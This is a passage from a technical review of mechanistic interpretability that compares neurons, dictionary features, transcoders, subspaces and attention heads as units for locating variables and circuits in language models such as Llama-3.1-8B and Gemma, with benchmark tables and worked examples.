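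Each test starts from a variable that the model might compute. To add 17 and 25, for example, a person carries a 1 from the ones column to the tens column, while adding 30 and 47 involves no carry. If the model represents the carry as a separate variable, patching it from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B gave the answer the hypothesis predicted. Each figure is a percentage averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

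| Variable | DAS | Coordinates | Principal components | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option, colour questions | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Position of the right option, science questions | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Letter of the right option, science questions | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
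| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

SAE features scored below coordinates in every row, even though the researchers selected both the same way. Supervised selection was therefore not enough to make these dictionaries competitive.

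Residual-stream coordinates did well even though the architecture gives no reason to expect them to mean anything. A mask can succeed if it selects many of them. Suppose a concept lies along a random direction. The half of the coordinates with the largest weights contains about 93% of the direction's squared length, so patching that half transfers about 93% of the change in the concept. It also transfers about half of the change in any unrelated concept. A good mask score therefore does not show that single coordinates are meaningful. We also cannot infer from these results how MLP activations would have performed.

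The row for the letter of the right option shows why the layer matters. Patching the whole vector worked 100% of the time at the best layer, and three of the four more selective methods reached 99% or 100%. Once the model has selected a letter, the vector at the last token mainly passes it on, so patching almost any unit that includes the letter will work. The choice of unit matters more where the vector also contains information that the patch should not change.

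None of the methods found strong evidence of a carry variable. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may represent it nonlinearly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a later competition based on the benchmark made substantial gains in locating causal variables by using nonlinear maps. But Sutter and colleagues had shown that a sufficiently flexible map can produce a perfect match even on an untrained model, so these gains need to be checked against a model with random weights.

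For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the benchmark used the four S-inhibition heads from the original circuit instead of the residual stream. These heads carry both the repeated name and its position. The best assignment of whole heads gave three to the position and one to the name. Selecting subspaces within the heads predicted the model's logits more accurately, reducing the mean squared error from 2.45 to 2.20 for the position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for the name. Heads are therefore good units for finding the information in this task, but subspaces separate it better.

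### Circuits of connections and circuits of coordinates

The benchmark's other track compares methods for finding circuits. Mueller and colleagues ranked the parts of a model, kept between 0.1% and 100% of them, and patched the rest with activations from another prompt. They then summarised faithfulness f over all circuit sizes k in two ways:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR (circuit performance ratio) measures how well circuits perform the task, so higher is better. CMD (circuit-model distance) measures how far a circuit's performance is from the full model's, so 0 is best. If a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size, its CPR is 1.5 and its CMD is 0.5. Circuits that matched the full model exactly would have a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0, so the method does better than an exact match on CPR but worse on CMD.

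The table compares two kinds of circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. One consists of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, and the other of coordinates of their output vectors. The researchers ranked the connections and the coordinates with integrated gradients.

| Task | CMD, connections | CMD, coordinates | CPR, connections | CPR, coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.01 | 0.19 | 2.08 | 0.42 |
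| Arithmetic | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| Colour questions | 0.14 | 0.33 | 1.05 | 1.87 |
| Easy science questions | 0.11 | 0.67 | 1.04 | 0.26 |
| Harder science questions | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.26 |

Connections did better in nearly every case. On the colour questions, however, coordinates had the better CPR and the worse CMD. For those questions, a researcher looking for the parts that help the model answer correctly would prefer coordinates, while one who wants to reproduce the model's behaviour, including its mistakes, would prefer connections.

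The way the benchmark counts circuit size also affects these results. Suppose a block's output has 1,000 coordinates and goes to 100 later units. A connection to one later unit counts as 1. A single coordinate counts as 0.1, because it is 1/1,000 of each of the 100 connections.

If a task needs the whole vector at only one later unit, a circuit of connections has a size of 1 and a circuit of coordinates has a size of 100. If the task needs one coordinate at every later unit, the circuit of connections has a size of 100 and the circuit of coordinates has a size of 0.1. Mueller and colleagues think coordinates probably did badly because including so many connections made their circuits larger.

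Measuring each connection's effect exactly did not always produce the best circuit. On indirect object identification in a small Qwen model, exact patching gave a CMD of 0.49, worse than the 0.02 from integrated gradients. The researchers had used fewer examples for exact patching because it was slow. They also noted that testing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together. In the later competition, combining several methods and filtering out parts with unstable contributions both helped.

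### Circuits that recur and circuits that are specific

A circuit can be faithful without revealing much about a particular task. It may include components that the model needs for everything, so that removing them would harm performance on any task. It may also vary so much between examples that it doesn't describe the task in general. Li and Subramani measured both problems, using neurons in the strict sense.

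They studied addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, colour questions, and easy and harder science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the highest-ranked 10% of units. The task's circuit contained every unit that appeared in at least half of these example circuits. They then calculated:

- **Reuse** is the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.
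- **The specificity gap** is the fall in accuracy when they ablated a task's own circuit, minus the average fall when they ablated the circuits of the other five tasks.

| Measure and attribution method | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

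The coarse units recurred across examples but were barely specific to a task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLP blocks. If two tasks use different neurons in the same block, a circuit made of whole blocks will still show both tasks using that block.

By contrast, ablating a task's neurons harmed that task far more than ablating another task's neurons did, but few neurons recurred across examples. Indirect object identification was an exception, since ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. This fits the earlier evidence that attention heads perform much of the computation for that task.

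Li and Subramani also tried SAE features in Gemma-2-2B. The average specificity gap was 28.3% of baseline accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons, and features recurred only slightly more often than neurons. Replacing neurons with SAE features therefore did not solve the problem in this model.

The low reuse of neurons has at least two possible causes. Attribution scores for a single example may be noisy. The model may also use different neurons for different examples of what a person would call the same task.

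### Arithmetic

Research on arithmetic gives some support to the idea that a model uses different neurons for different examples. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2025) found a sparse set of important neurons that implement simple heuristics. Each neuron responds to a numerical pattern, such as an operand within a certain range, and promotes answers that fit it. They sorted the neurons by type and found that the heuristics together explained most of the model's accuracy.

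For example, suppose a model has to add 47 and 38. One neuron promotes every answer from 80 to 89, and another promotes every answer that ends in 5. The only answer both promote is 85, though neither neuron computes the sum. For 12 + 13, the second neuron would still help, but a neuron for a different range would replace the first.

A model that works this way would reuse only some of its neurons from one sum to the next. It also wouldn't need a separate carry variable, which could explain why the benchmark found so little evidence of one. But the two studies tested different hypotheses and units, so this explanation is only a possibility.

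Feucht and colleagues (2026) used learned subspaces to find 28 neurons for base-10 addition. Subspaces and neurons can therefore be complementary, since a researcher can use a subspace to locate a quantity and then look for the neurons that compute it.

Li and Subramani also found addition unusual at the level of heads and blocks. They ablated only the components that belonged to one task's circuit but not to another's. For most tasks, this reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the intended one. Ablating the components specific to addition removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks.

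### Neurons that regulate confidence

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, described two kinds of neurons that affect how confident a model is in its next word. Token frequency neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency, which moves the prediction towards or away from general token frequencies. Entropy neurons have large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits, and act mainly through the final layer normalisation.

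A small example shows how entropy neurons can work. Suppose the final residual vector is (4, 3), and the output depends only on the first coordinate. Dividing by the vector's length, 5, scales this coordinate to 0.8. If a neuron raises the second coordinate from 3 to 7.5, the length becomes 8.5 and the scaled first coordinate falls to 0.47. If the difference between the logits of two candidate words is five times this scaled coordinate, the difference drops from 4 to about 2.35. The probability of the more likely word then falls from 98% to 91%, but the ranking of the two words stays the same.

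Neurons are a natural unit here because a single neuron's output weights explain its effect. Accuracy might not reflect this effect, because the model's preferred word stays the same. RelP would give no credit to the part of the effect that passes through the divisor in layer normalisation, because it holds that divisor constant. Measuring the entropy of the output, which describes how evenly the model spreads its probability over words, would detect the change.

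### Factual recall

Factual recall is one of the few behaviours on which researchers have directly compared dictionary features with MLP activations. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 on factual prompts. They used a refined version of the knowledge-neuron method to find neurons, and took features from public SAEs. They set the selected units to zero and measured the relative fall in the probability of the correct answer.

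| Unit | Fall in probability, 2B | Fall in probability, 9B | Interpretability, 2B | Interpretability, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the residual stream after the MLP | 85% | 84% | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Features of the residual stream after attention | 42% | 55% | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Features of MLP activations | 73% | 78% | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Neurons | 45% | 43% | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The interpretability score is adapted from Bills and colleagues, with GPT-4o-mini predicting the activations. Features scored much higher than neurons. Unlike neurons, features after the MLP also stayed mostly inactive on unrelated facts.

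The causal comparison needs more caution because the strongest features came from the residual stream, where removing one feature can erase information that many neurons supplied. The fairest comparison is between neurons and features of MLP activations, because both describe the same vector. Features still had a larger effect in that comparison, with a fall of 73% in the smaller model, compared with 45% for neurons.

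That comparison also has a problem, because Chen and colleagues did not add the SAE's error term back when they ablated a feature. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from reconstruction errors, which zeroing a neuron does not cause.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether features could help erase private information. They trained the models on 1,500 invented facts, such as a person's social security number, with six wordings of each. They then used features or neurons to choose which MLP weights to set to zero. The feature method prevented correct answers about 80% of the time, compared with about 65% for neurons. On new wordings, those rates were about 70% and 25%. The models still answered about 70% of unrelated questions correctly after the feature edits, compared with about 20% after the neuron edits.

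These results favour features for this application, but the neuron method removed all of a neuron's output weights, while the feature method removed only selected weights. Some of the feature method's advantage may therefore come from its finer edits.

### Detecting and steering concepts

A unit can detect a concept just by responding when the concept is present, but it can steer a model only if changing it produces the concept in the output. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured both abilities in *AxBench*, using two chat models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They tested 500 concepts at each of two layers per model and generated 144 training examples for each concept.

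The detection score was the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, another language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three. A low rating lowers this more than it lowers an ordinary average. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 0.5 have an average of 1.5 but a harmonic mean of 1.

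| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes the model with a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both purposes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
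| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The linear probe was nearly the best detector but one of the worst ways to steer. The difference of means detected concepts about as well and steered better, consistent with the earlier comparison of the two methods. Using the training examples to choose the SAE's features raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered its steering score.

The high score for word counts suggests that many texts contained obvious verbal clues, so this was not always a demanding test of whether a method had found a concept. The steering results also depend on the quality of the SAE labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that these labels tended to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. They did not test individual neurons.

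Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, challenged AxBench's steering result. When they selected and labelled features with their own supervised method, SAEs came close to the reference score for LoRA. This suggests that AxBench had measured poor feature selection as well as the limits of SAE features. But needing supervision weakens one of the main practical advantages of SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen also found evidence that good steering might not require very sparse features.

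*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) tested whether SAE features help with detection under four difficult conditions: small datasets, rare concepts, incorrect labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE features sometimes beat ordinary probes on individual datasets, but adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. This agrees with Google DeepMind's results on harmful requests.

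### Patterns that people recognise

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) compared units from two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, in three online experiments with 481 participants. They counted a unit as interpretable if participants could see a common pattern in the images that activated it most and identify the same pattern in new images.

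Units from learned dictionaries were consistently more interpretable than the networks' own neurons, and the difference was larger in deeper layers. The choice of unit also affected comparisons between networks, since ResNet50 was more interpretable than VGG16 when measured with dictionary units but not when measured with neurons.

This is stronger evidence about interpretability than a rating by one member of a research team. But the participants judged only what activated each unit. The experiments didn't test whether changing the units would change the networks' classifications.

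### Units by behaviour

The table lists the best-supported unit for each behaviour or goal. In several rows, the evidence comes from a single study or from tests that left out a plausible alternative.

| Behaviour or goal | Best-supported unit | Evidence | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one attribute of an entity | Subspace | Huang and colleagues; Mueller and colleagues | Needs labelled examples; some attributes may be inseparable |
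| Copy a name from earlier in a sentence | Attention heads, with subspaces inside them | Wang and colleagues; Mueller and colleagues | The heads still depend on MLP blocks |
| Add numbers | Neurons | Nikankin and colleagues; Feucht and colleagues | Different sums may use different neurons |
| Regulate confidence | Neurons | Stolfo and colleagues | Accuracy may not reveal the effect |
| Recall a fact | Dictionary features | Chen and colleagues | Reconstruction errors may increase their measured effect |
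| Make subjects and verbs agree | Dictionary features or neurons | Marks and colleagues; Arora and colleagues | The ranking depends on which vector supplies the neurons |
| Separate the machinery of unrelated tasks | Neurons or dictionary features | Li and Subramani | Few units recur across examples |
| Control refusal | Direction | Arditi and colleagues | Several directions can have this effect |
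| Detect a labelled concept | Direction | Wu and colleagues | A good detector may have little causal effect |
| Steer towards a concept | Trained direction, if prompting is not an option | Wu and colleagues | Well-selected SAE features may also work |
| Find an unwanted cue without labels for it | Dictionary features | Marks and colleagues | Another dictionary may divide the cue differently |
| Show people what activates an image classifier | Dictionary features | Colin and colleagues | The study did not measure causal effects |

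### Choosing a unit for multiple-choice questions

Suppose a researcher wants to know how Llama-3.1-8B answers a question such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" with four lettered options. She hypothesizes that the model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. To test this, she needs a unit that represents the position separately from the letter.

She begins with a pair of prompts that can distinguish the correct answer's position from its letter. In the original prompt, the options are lettered A, B, C and D, and the fourth is correct. In the other, they are lettered E, Z, F and L, and the third is correct. If she patches only the position into the original prompt, the answer should change from D to C. If she patches only the letter, it should change to F.

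Next, she patches the whole residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time. Layers where the answer becomes C are good candidates for holding the position. Layers where the answer becomes F are too late, because the model has probably already looked up the letter. This takes only 32 patched runs per prompt pair.

At the promising layers, she then needs a finer unit. DAS is a good choice because she has a specific hypothesis and can make labelled prompt pairs. On the benchmark's colour questions, DAS changed the position correctly 91% of the time at the best layer, compared with 73% for a mask on coordinates and 65% for SAE features.

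The whole vector may have scored only 68% because it can also contain the letter, which produces the wrong answer in this test. The low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that DAS used a dormant pathway.

She should still treat the 91% with caution. The benchmark has 110 training questions and only 50 in its public test set. If the score came from 50 independent prompt pairs, its standard error would be about 4 percentage points. Choosing the best of 32 layers could also inflate the score. She should choose the layer and the number of dimensions on separate validation questions, then test the result once on new ones. A copy of the model with random weights can serve as a control.

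The subspace shows where the model represents the position, but not how the model computes it. To study the computation, she can use the activation's value along the subspace as the output measure and estimate how much each neuron and attention head in earlier layers affects it. If she used the final letter instead, neurons that promote "C" might rank highly even if they play no part in finding the position.

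She then patches the highest-ranked units and compares their effect with that of random sets of the same size. She should include the heads because the information has to move from the options to the last token. She should also repeat the test with different colours and objects, since the neurons that matter for one question may not matter for another.

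## Circuits built from neurons again, 2026

Marks and colleagues had left MLP activations, which are neurons in the strict sense, out of their agreement benchmark. In 2026, several research groups returned to these neurons and got much better results.

### The agreement benchmark with MLP activations

Arora and colleagues ran the four agreement tasks on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, they scored every candidate unit on 300 sentence pairs, kept the k highest-scoring units, and measured the faithfulness and completeness of the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs. They repeated this for many values of k and for seven kinds of unit. Four were coordinates of MLP activations, MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream. The other three were SAE features of MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream. As in the original benchmark, a circuit of SAE features could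 also include error terms.

With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Switching to RelP closed the remaining gap, and about 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP improved SAE circuits only slightly for MLP outputs and not at all for the residual stream.

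The choice of vector may matter so much because the down-projection distributes each neuron's signal over many coordinates. If one neuron encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, the down-projection multiplies its activation by a column of 4,096 weights and adds the result to the MLP output. A circuit of MLP activations needs only that neuron to preserve the signal, while a circuit of MLP outputs needs most of the 4,096 coordinates. The attribution scores are consistent with this explanation. Scores for MLP activations had a wider spread and more outliers, so a few top units accounted for more of the effect. The top activations were also found throughout the model, while the top MLP outputs lay mostly in the last two layers.

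The figure of 200 counts a neuron at two token positions as two units, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower.

Mean ablation also helps keep these circuits small. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on every agreement sentence and the model needs it to predict any verb. If the averages come from agreement sentences, replacing the activation with its average leaves it at 2, so the circuit doesn't have to include the neuron. The 200 neurons are therefore the ones whose activations vary between sentences in ways that affect the verb form. The circuits also exclude attention heads, which keep running as usual and carry information from the subject to the verb.

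Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment without sentence pairs, because few interesting behaviours come with matched prompts. They estimated each neuron's effect relative to an activation of zero instead of its activation on the other sentence. MLP activations again gave small circuits, under both zero and mean ablation, so their advantage over MLP outputs is less likely to come from the type of ablation.

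They also tested two Gemma models. Circuits of MLP activations were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs in Gemma-2-2B, and they were also much smaller in Gemma-2-9B. Neurons were competitive with SAE features in both models, though in Gemma-2-2B they reportedly approached the SAEs' performance without equalling it. Circuits were about the same size whether the SAEs had about 16,000 features or about 65,000. The evidence that MLP activations beat MLP outputs is therefore stronger than the evidence that neurons and SAE features are equal. All of this evidence comes from short sentences built on four templates, and the new test sentences follow the same templates.

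Arora and colleagues inspected a circuit of 500 units for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars" to see what its neurons do. At the subject, most of the circuit's neurons were in middle layers and tracked whether the noun is plural. At the last noun, just before the verb, most were in very late layers and tracked the form of the verb. One neuron in layer 17 activates positively on plural nouns in several languages.

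Researchers now often treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, called poles, and describe each one separately. For example, a neuron in layer 19 activates negatively on plural English subjects such as "they". Its positive activations are less consistent, but many occur on plural forms of the verb meaning "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese.

### From Dallas to Austin

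Subject-verb agreement needs only one piece of information about the subject. Arora and colleagues also tested neurons on a task with an intermediate step, using questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues had used cross-layer transcoders to find features for these steps in one of Anthropic's Claude models (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025).

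Arora and colleagues put 50 such questions to the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. For each question, they added up the five highest next-token logits and kept every neuron that accounted for at least 0.5% of the total. They left out 12 neurons that appeared in circuits for every dataset and at many token positions, since these gave no information about the particular task.

For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched the groups of transcoder features in Claude: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

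They then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, all except "state", this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's description. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state.

One neuron in the "say a capital" group, in layer 23, had a consistent effect across the 50 questions in the dataset. Its negative pole is described as responding to the word "is" in text about state capitals. The researchers scaled the neuron's activation from zero to twice its normal value, and in most cases this alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This is good evidence that the neuron helps the model take the second step.

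The larger circuit needs more caution because two choices could make it look tidier than it is. People chose the 23 neurons, about 9% of the 257, because their descriptions made sense, and the researchers chose a separate factor for each group.

A neuron's description can also leave out what the neuron does in a particular task. Arora and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose attribution scores depended on the last digit of the answer. For every digit, they found at least one neuron that separated the sums ending in that digit from the rest with an AUROC (the ranking probability that AxBench used for detection) of at least 0.9.

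One of the best neurons for answers ending in 7 had a description about years in texts on US presidents, such as 2017 and 1797. As a check, the researchers also searched for neurons for the answer's remainder after division by other numbers. No neuron did much better than chance for divisors that share no factor with 10, such as 3 and 7, so the search doesn't find neurons for just any pattern.

In another test, they asked the model for the opposites of six words in nine languages. Hundreds of neurons tracked the language of the prompt, and tens tracked a word's meaning or a category such as temperature. But no neuron represented the idea of an opposite on every prompt, and no single neuron controlled the language of the answer. The earlier transcoder study had found comparable language and meaning features, so neurons again reproduced much of its result.

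### Models trained to have small circuits

A circuit includes the connections between neurons as well as the neurons themselves. For the agreement tasks, Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and ranked the connections between them. With RelP, about 100,000 connections gave a faithfulness of more than 80%. That is too many to follow by hand, and the researchers listed the size of neuron circuits among their method's main limitations.

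One response is to train a different kind of model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training. Each neuron in an ordinary model such as Llama-3.1-8B takes input from all 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream, but a neuron in a weight-sparse model has only a few connections, so there is less to trace. The circuits were smaller and easier to separate from one another.

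The SoLU models of Elhage and colleagues discouraged many neurons from being active at once, whereas weight-sparse models limit how many connections each neuron has. Both approaches change the model that researchers study. A clean circuit in a weight-sparse transformer shows one way a network can perform a task, but an ordinary network trained on the same text may perform it differently.

Arora and colleagues suggest that ordinary architectures may already be moving towards sparsity. Gated MLPs may let a block hold more concepts without making its activations less sparse. Mixture-of-experts models split an MLP block into many smaller blocks, called experts, and send each token to only a few, so most neurons are inactive on any given token.

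### Neurons inside transcoders

If neurons give compact circuits, transcoders may be learning some of those same neurons as features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) looked for individual neurons among the features of 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

All these models have gated MLPs. The activation of a neuron with input x is

a = σ(g) · u, where g = w_gate · x and u = w_up · x

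Here w_gate and w_up are the neuron's two sets of input weights. The activation is large only when g is large and positive and u is far from zero, and the sign of u determines the sign of a. For large g, σ(g) is close to g, and the gradient of a with respect to x is approximately

u · w_gate + g · w_up

The gradient points along w_up + w_gate if u equals g, and along w_up − w_gate if u equals −g. The two sets of weights are nearly perpendicular in these models, so the positive and negative poles respond to quite different inputs. Both poles use the same output weights, so their effects on the residual stream are exact opposites. Someone looking for one description of both poles may therefore call a neuron polysemantic when each pole has a clear meaning.

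A transcoder feature also has an input direction and an output direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski called it a neuron feature if both directions had a high cosine similarity to those of the same neuron, usually above 0.6 or 0.7. In most of the transcoders, features that met this condition formed a separate cluster, so the result does not depend heavily on the exact threshold. The table shows how common neuron features were about two thirds of the way through several models, with a threshold of 0.6.

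| Model | Features in the transcoder | Neuron features, share of dictionary | Neuron features, share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 262,000 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 262,000 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 262,000 | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 262,000 | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 164,000 | 4.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 164,000 | 11.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32,000 | 39.4% | 64.9% |
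| Llama 3.2 1B (cross-layer) | 32,000 | 13.0% | 38.0% |

Neuron features were a minority of every dictionary, but they accounted for more than half of the activations in most dictionaries because they were active, on average, over ten times as often as other features. Their share of the dictionary rose with the size of the Gemma model, partly because larger models have more neurons per layer while the transcoders stayed the same size.

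The match between a neuron and its feature was close but not exact. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature was typically active about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the same texts. Neuron features were almost absent from the model's earliest layers but accounted for more than half of all activations in the middle of the model.

Some previously described features turned out to match single neurons. Anthropic researchers had found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track a character's position within a line and help the model decide when to start a new one. Shabalin and Piotrowski found eight clear features of this type in layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, seven of which each followed the activity of a single neuron.

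### Are the other features real?

Shabalin and Piotrowski suspected that many of the remaining features reflect the transcoder's training more than the model. They trained pairs of transcoders with different random seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features that appeared in both. With 32,000 features per transcoder, about 9,800 appeared in both, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. With a million features per transcoder, about 22,000 appeared in both, and 10,500 of these were neuron features. Making the transcoders about 30 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of shared features.

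Those were TopK transcoders. With JumpReLU transcoders of 262,000 features, about 67,000 features recurred across seeds, though only about 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 recurring features did not match a neuron. These features weaken the claim that neurons are the only consistent structure a transcoder finds. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not investigate what they represent.

A second test used the Jacobian, the matrix describing how each coordinate of an MLP block's output responds to a small change in each coordinate of its input. Each active transcoder feature adds one term to the transcoder's Jacobian, so the researchers could check which features made it resemble the MLP's. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two matrices was about 0.3. It was about the same when they counted only the neuron features, and fell to about 0.05 when they counted only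 the others.

This result is less surprising than it looks, because the MLP's own Jacobian is a sum with one term for each neuron, so features that copy strong neurons will match some of those terms almost by definition. The test also covers only small changes to the input. Replacing an activation with its value on another prompt may have a quite different effect.

The starting weights were another reason for doubt. In one TopK transcoder, the input directions of features that matched neurons turned almost completely away from their random starting directions during training. Other features moved much less, with a median cosine of 0.48 to their starting directions. In a JumpReLU transcoder, however, most active features moved a long way, whether or not they matched neurons.

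Shabalin and Piotrowski then initialized the features with neuron directions instead of random ones. After training, 92% of the features still had an input direction whose cosine similarity to some neuron was above 0.5, compared with 11% after random initialization. The transcoder reached the same loss in less time. Two dictionaries can therefore approximate the block equally well even if only one consists mostly of directions close to neurons, so a low loss is not evidence that the model uses the features in either.

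### Where transcoders do better

Transcoders are clearly better than neurons at reconstructing an MLP block's output from a few active units. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with the block's own neurons after setting all but the most active neurons to zero. They reported the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for always predicting the average output. In Gemma 3 4B, the neurons scored above 1.

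Applying a learned linear map to the block's output improved the neurons' reconstruction, but transcoders still reconstructed the output better. In several models, however, neurons with the linear map did better than transcoders at keeping the model's predictions close to the original ones. The researchers measured this difference in predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

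Shabalin and Piotrowski concluded that transcoders learn some structure that helps reconstruction but has little effect on the model's behaviour. The comparison favoured the neurons, though, because the researchers trained the linear map partly to reduce the KL divergence, whereas standard transcoders are trained only to reproduce the block's output. Without the map, neurons did badly on both measures.

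The researchers built attribution graphs from each kind of unit. With 10 to 100 active units per token, the Gemma transcoders released by Google explained more of the model's output than neurons did, but the TopK transcoders did not.

Neurons did well at sparse probing. For each of 113 classification tasks, including sentiment, programming languages and facts, the researchers picked the single unit that best distinguished the two classes. Neurons scored at least as well as transcoder features in all eight models. Their average advantage in AUROC ranged from 0.011 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.071 in Gemma-2-2B, and it shrank when a probe could use more units.

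A unit can score well on such a test without representing the concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common two-word phrases, compared with the 21 compounds that Gurnee and colleagues had studied. Probes on neurons in Gemma 3 4B reached an average AUROC of 0.988. But the text that most strongly activated each selected neuron almost never contained the phrase, while for transcoder features it did in 75.6% of cases. The neurons could separate "social security" from the comparison texts, but they responded more strongly to other text.

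This advantage varied with the transcoder. In Qwen 3 4B, the most strongly activating text contained the phrase for 21.7% of features from a Matryoshka transcoder, 2.6% of features from an ordinary TopK transcoder, and 0.6% of neurons. In Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model, the figure was 20.1% for neurons in the experts. Having far more neurons may let a model use more of them for specific phrases. The phrase tests used only the first six layers, where neuron features are also rare, so early layers remain a weak point for single neurons.

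Transcoder features were also clearer than neurons at weaker activations. In a sorting test, Claude Haiku 4.5 received ten excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, and had to match a further excerpt to one of the two units. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts came only from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. Elhage and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their toy models.

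A transcoder can pick out a concept that has no neuron of its own. Gemma 3 4B has no single neuron for red in layer 22, and a prompt about the Russian word for "red" activated three neurons that also respond to other things. Transcoder features combined two to four neurons and responded only to red. The texts that activated both a neuron and its matching feature formed a cluster separate from the neuron's unrelated activations.

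### Groups of neurons in ordinary text

The phrase and colour examples suggest looking for small sets of neurons that work together. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for such groups in Llama-3.1-8B without choosing a behaviour first. They used ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, and proceeded as follows:

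1. At the last token of each prompt, they multiplied every neuron's activation by the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction. They kept the five neurons in each layer with the largest absolute scores.
2. They counted how often each pair of neurons appeared together in these lists, and compared the count with what chance would produce. If two neurons each appear on 1% of ten million prompts, chance alone puts them together about 1,000 times, give or take about 30. The researchers linked two neurons only if their count was at least eight standard deviations above chance, or about 1,250 in this example.
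3. An algorithm called Leiden divided the resulting network into groups of closely linked neurons. The researchers ran it at six settings, which produced larger or smaller groups, and pooled the results.
4. They set aside 17 neurons that appeared on more than 20% of prompts, which they called "always on", and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.
5. They tested the groups by zero ablation on about ten million new prompts.

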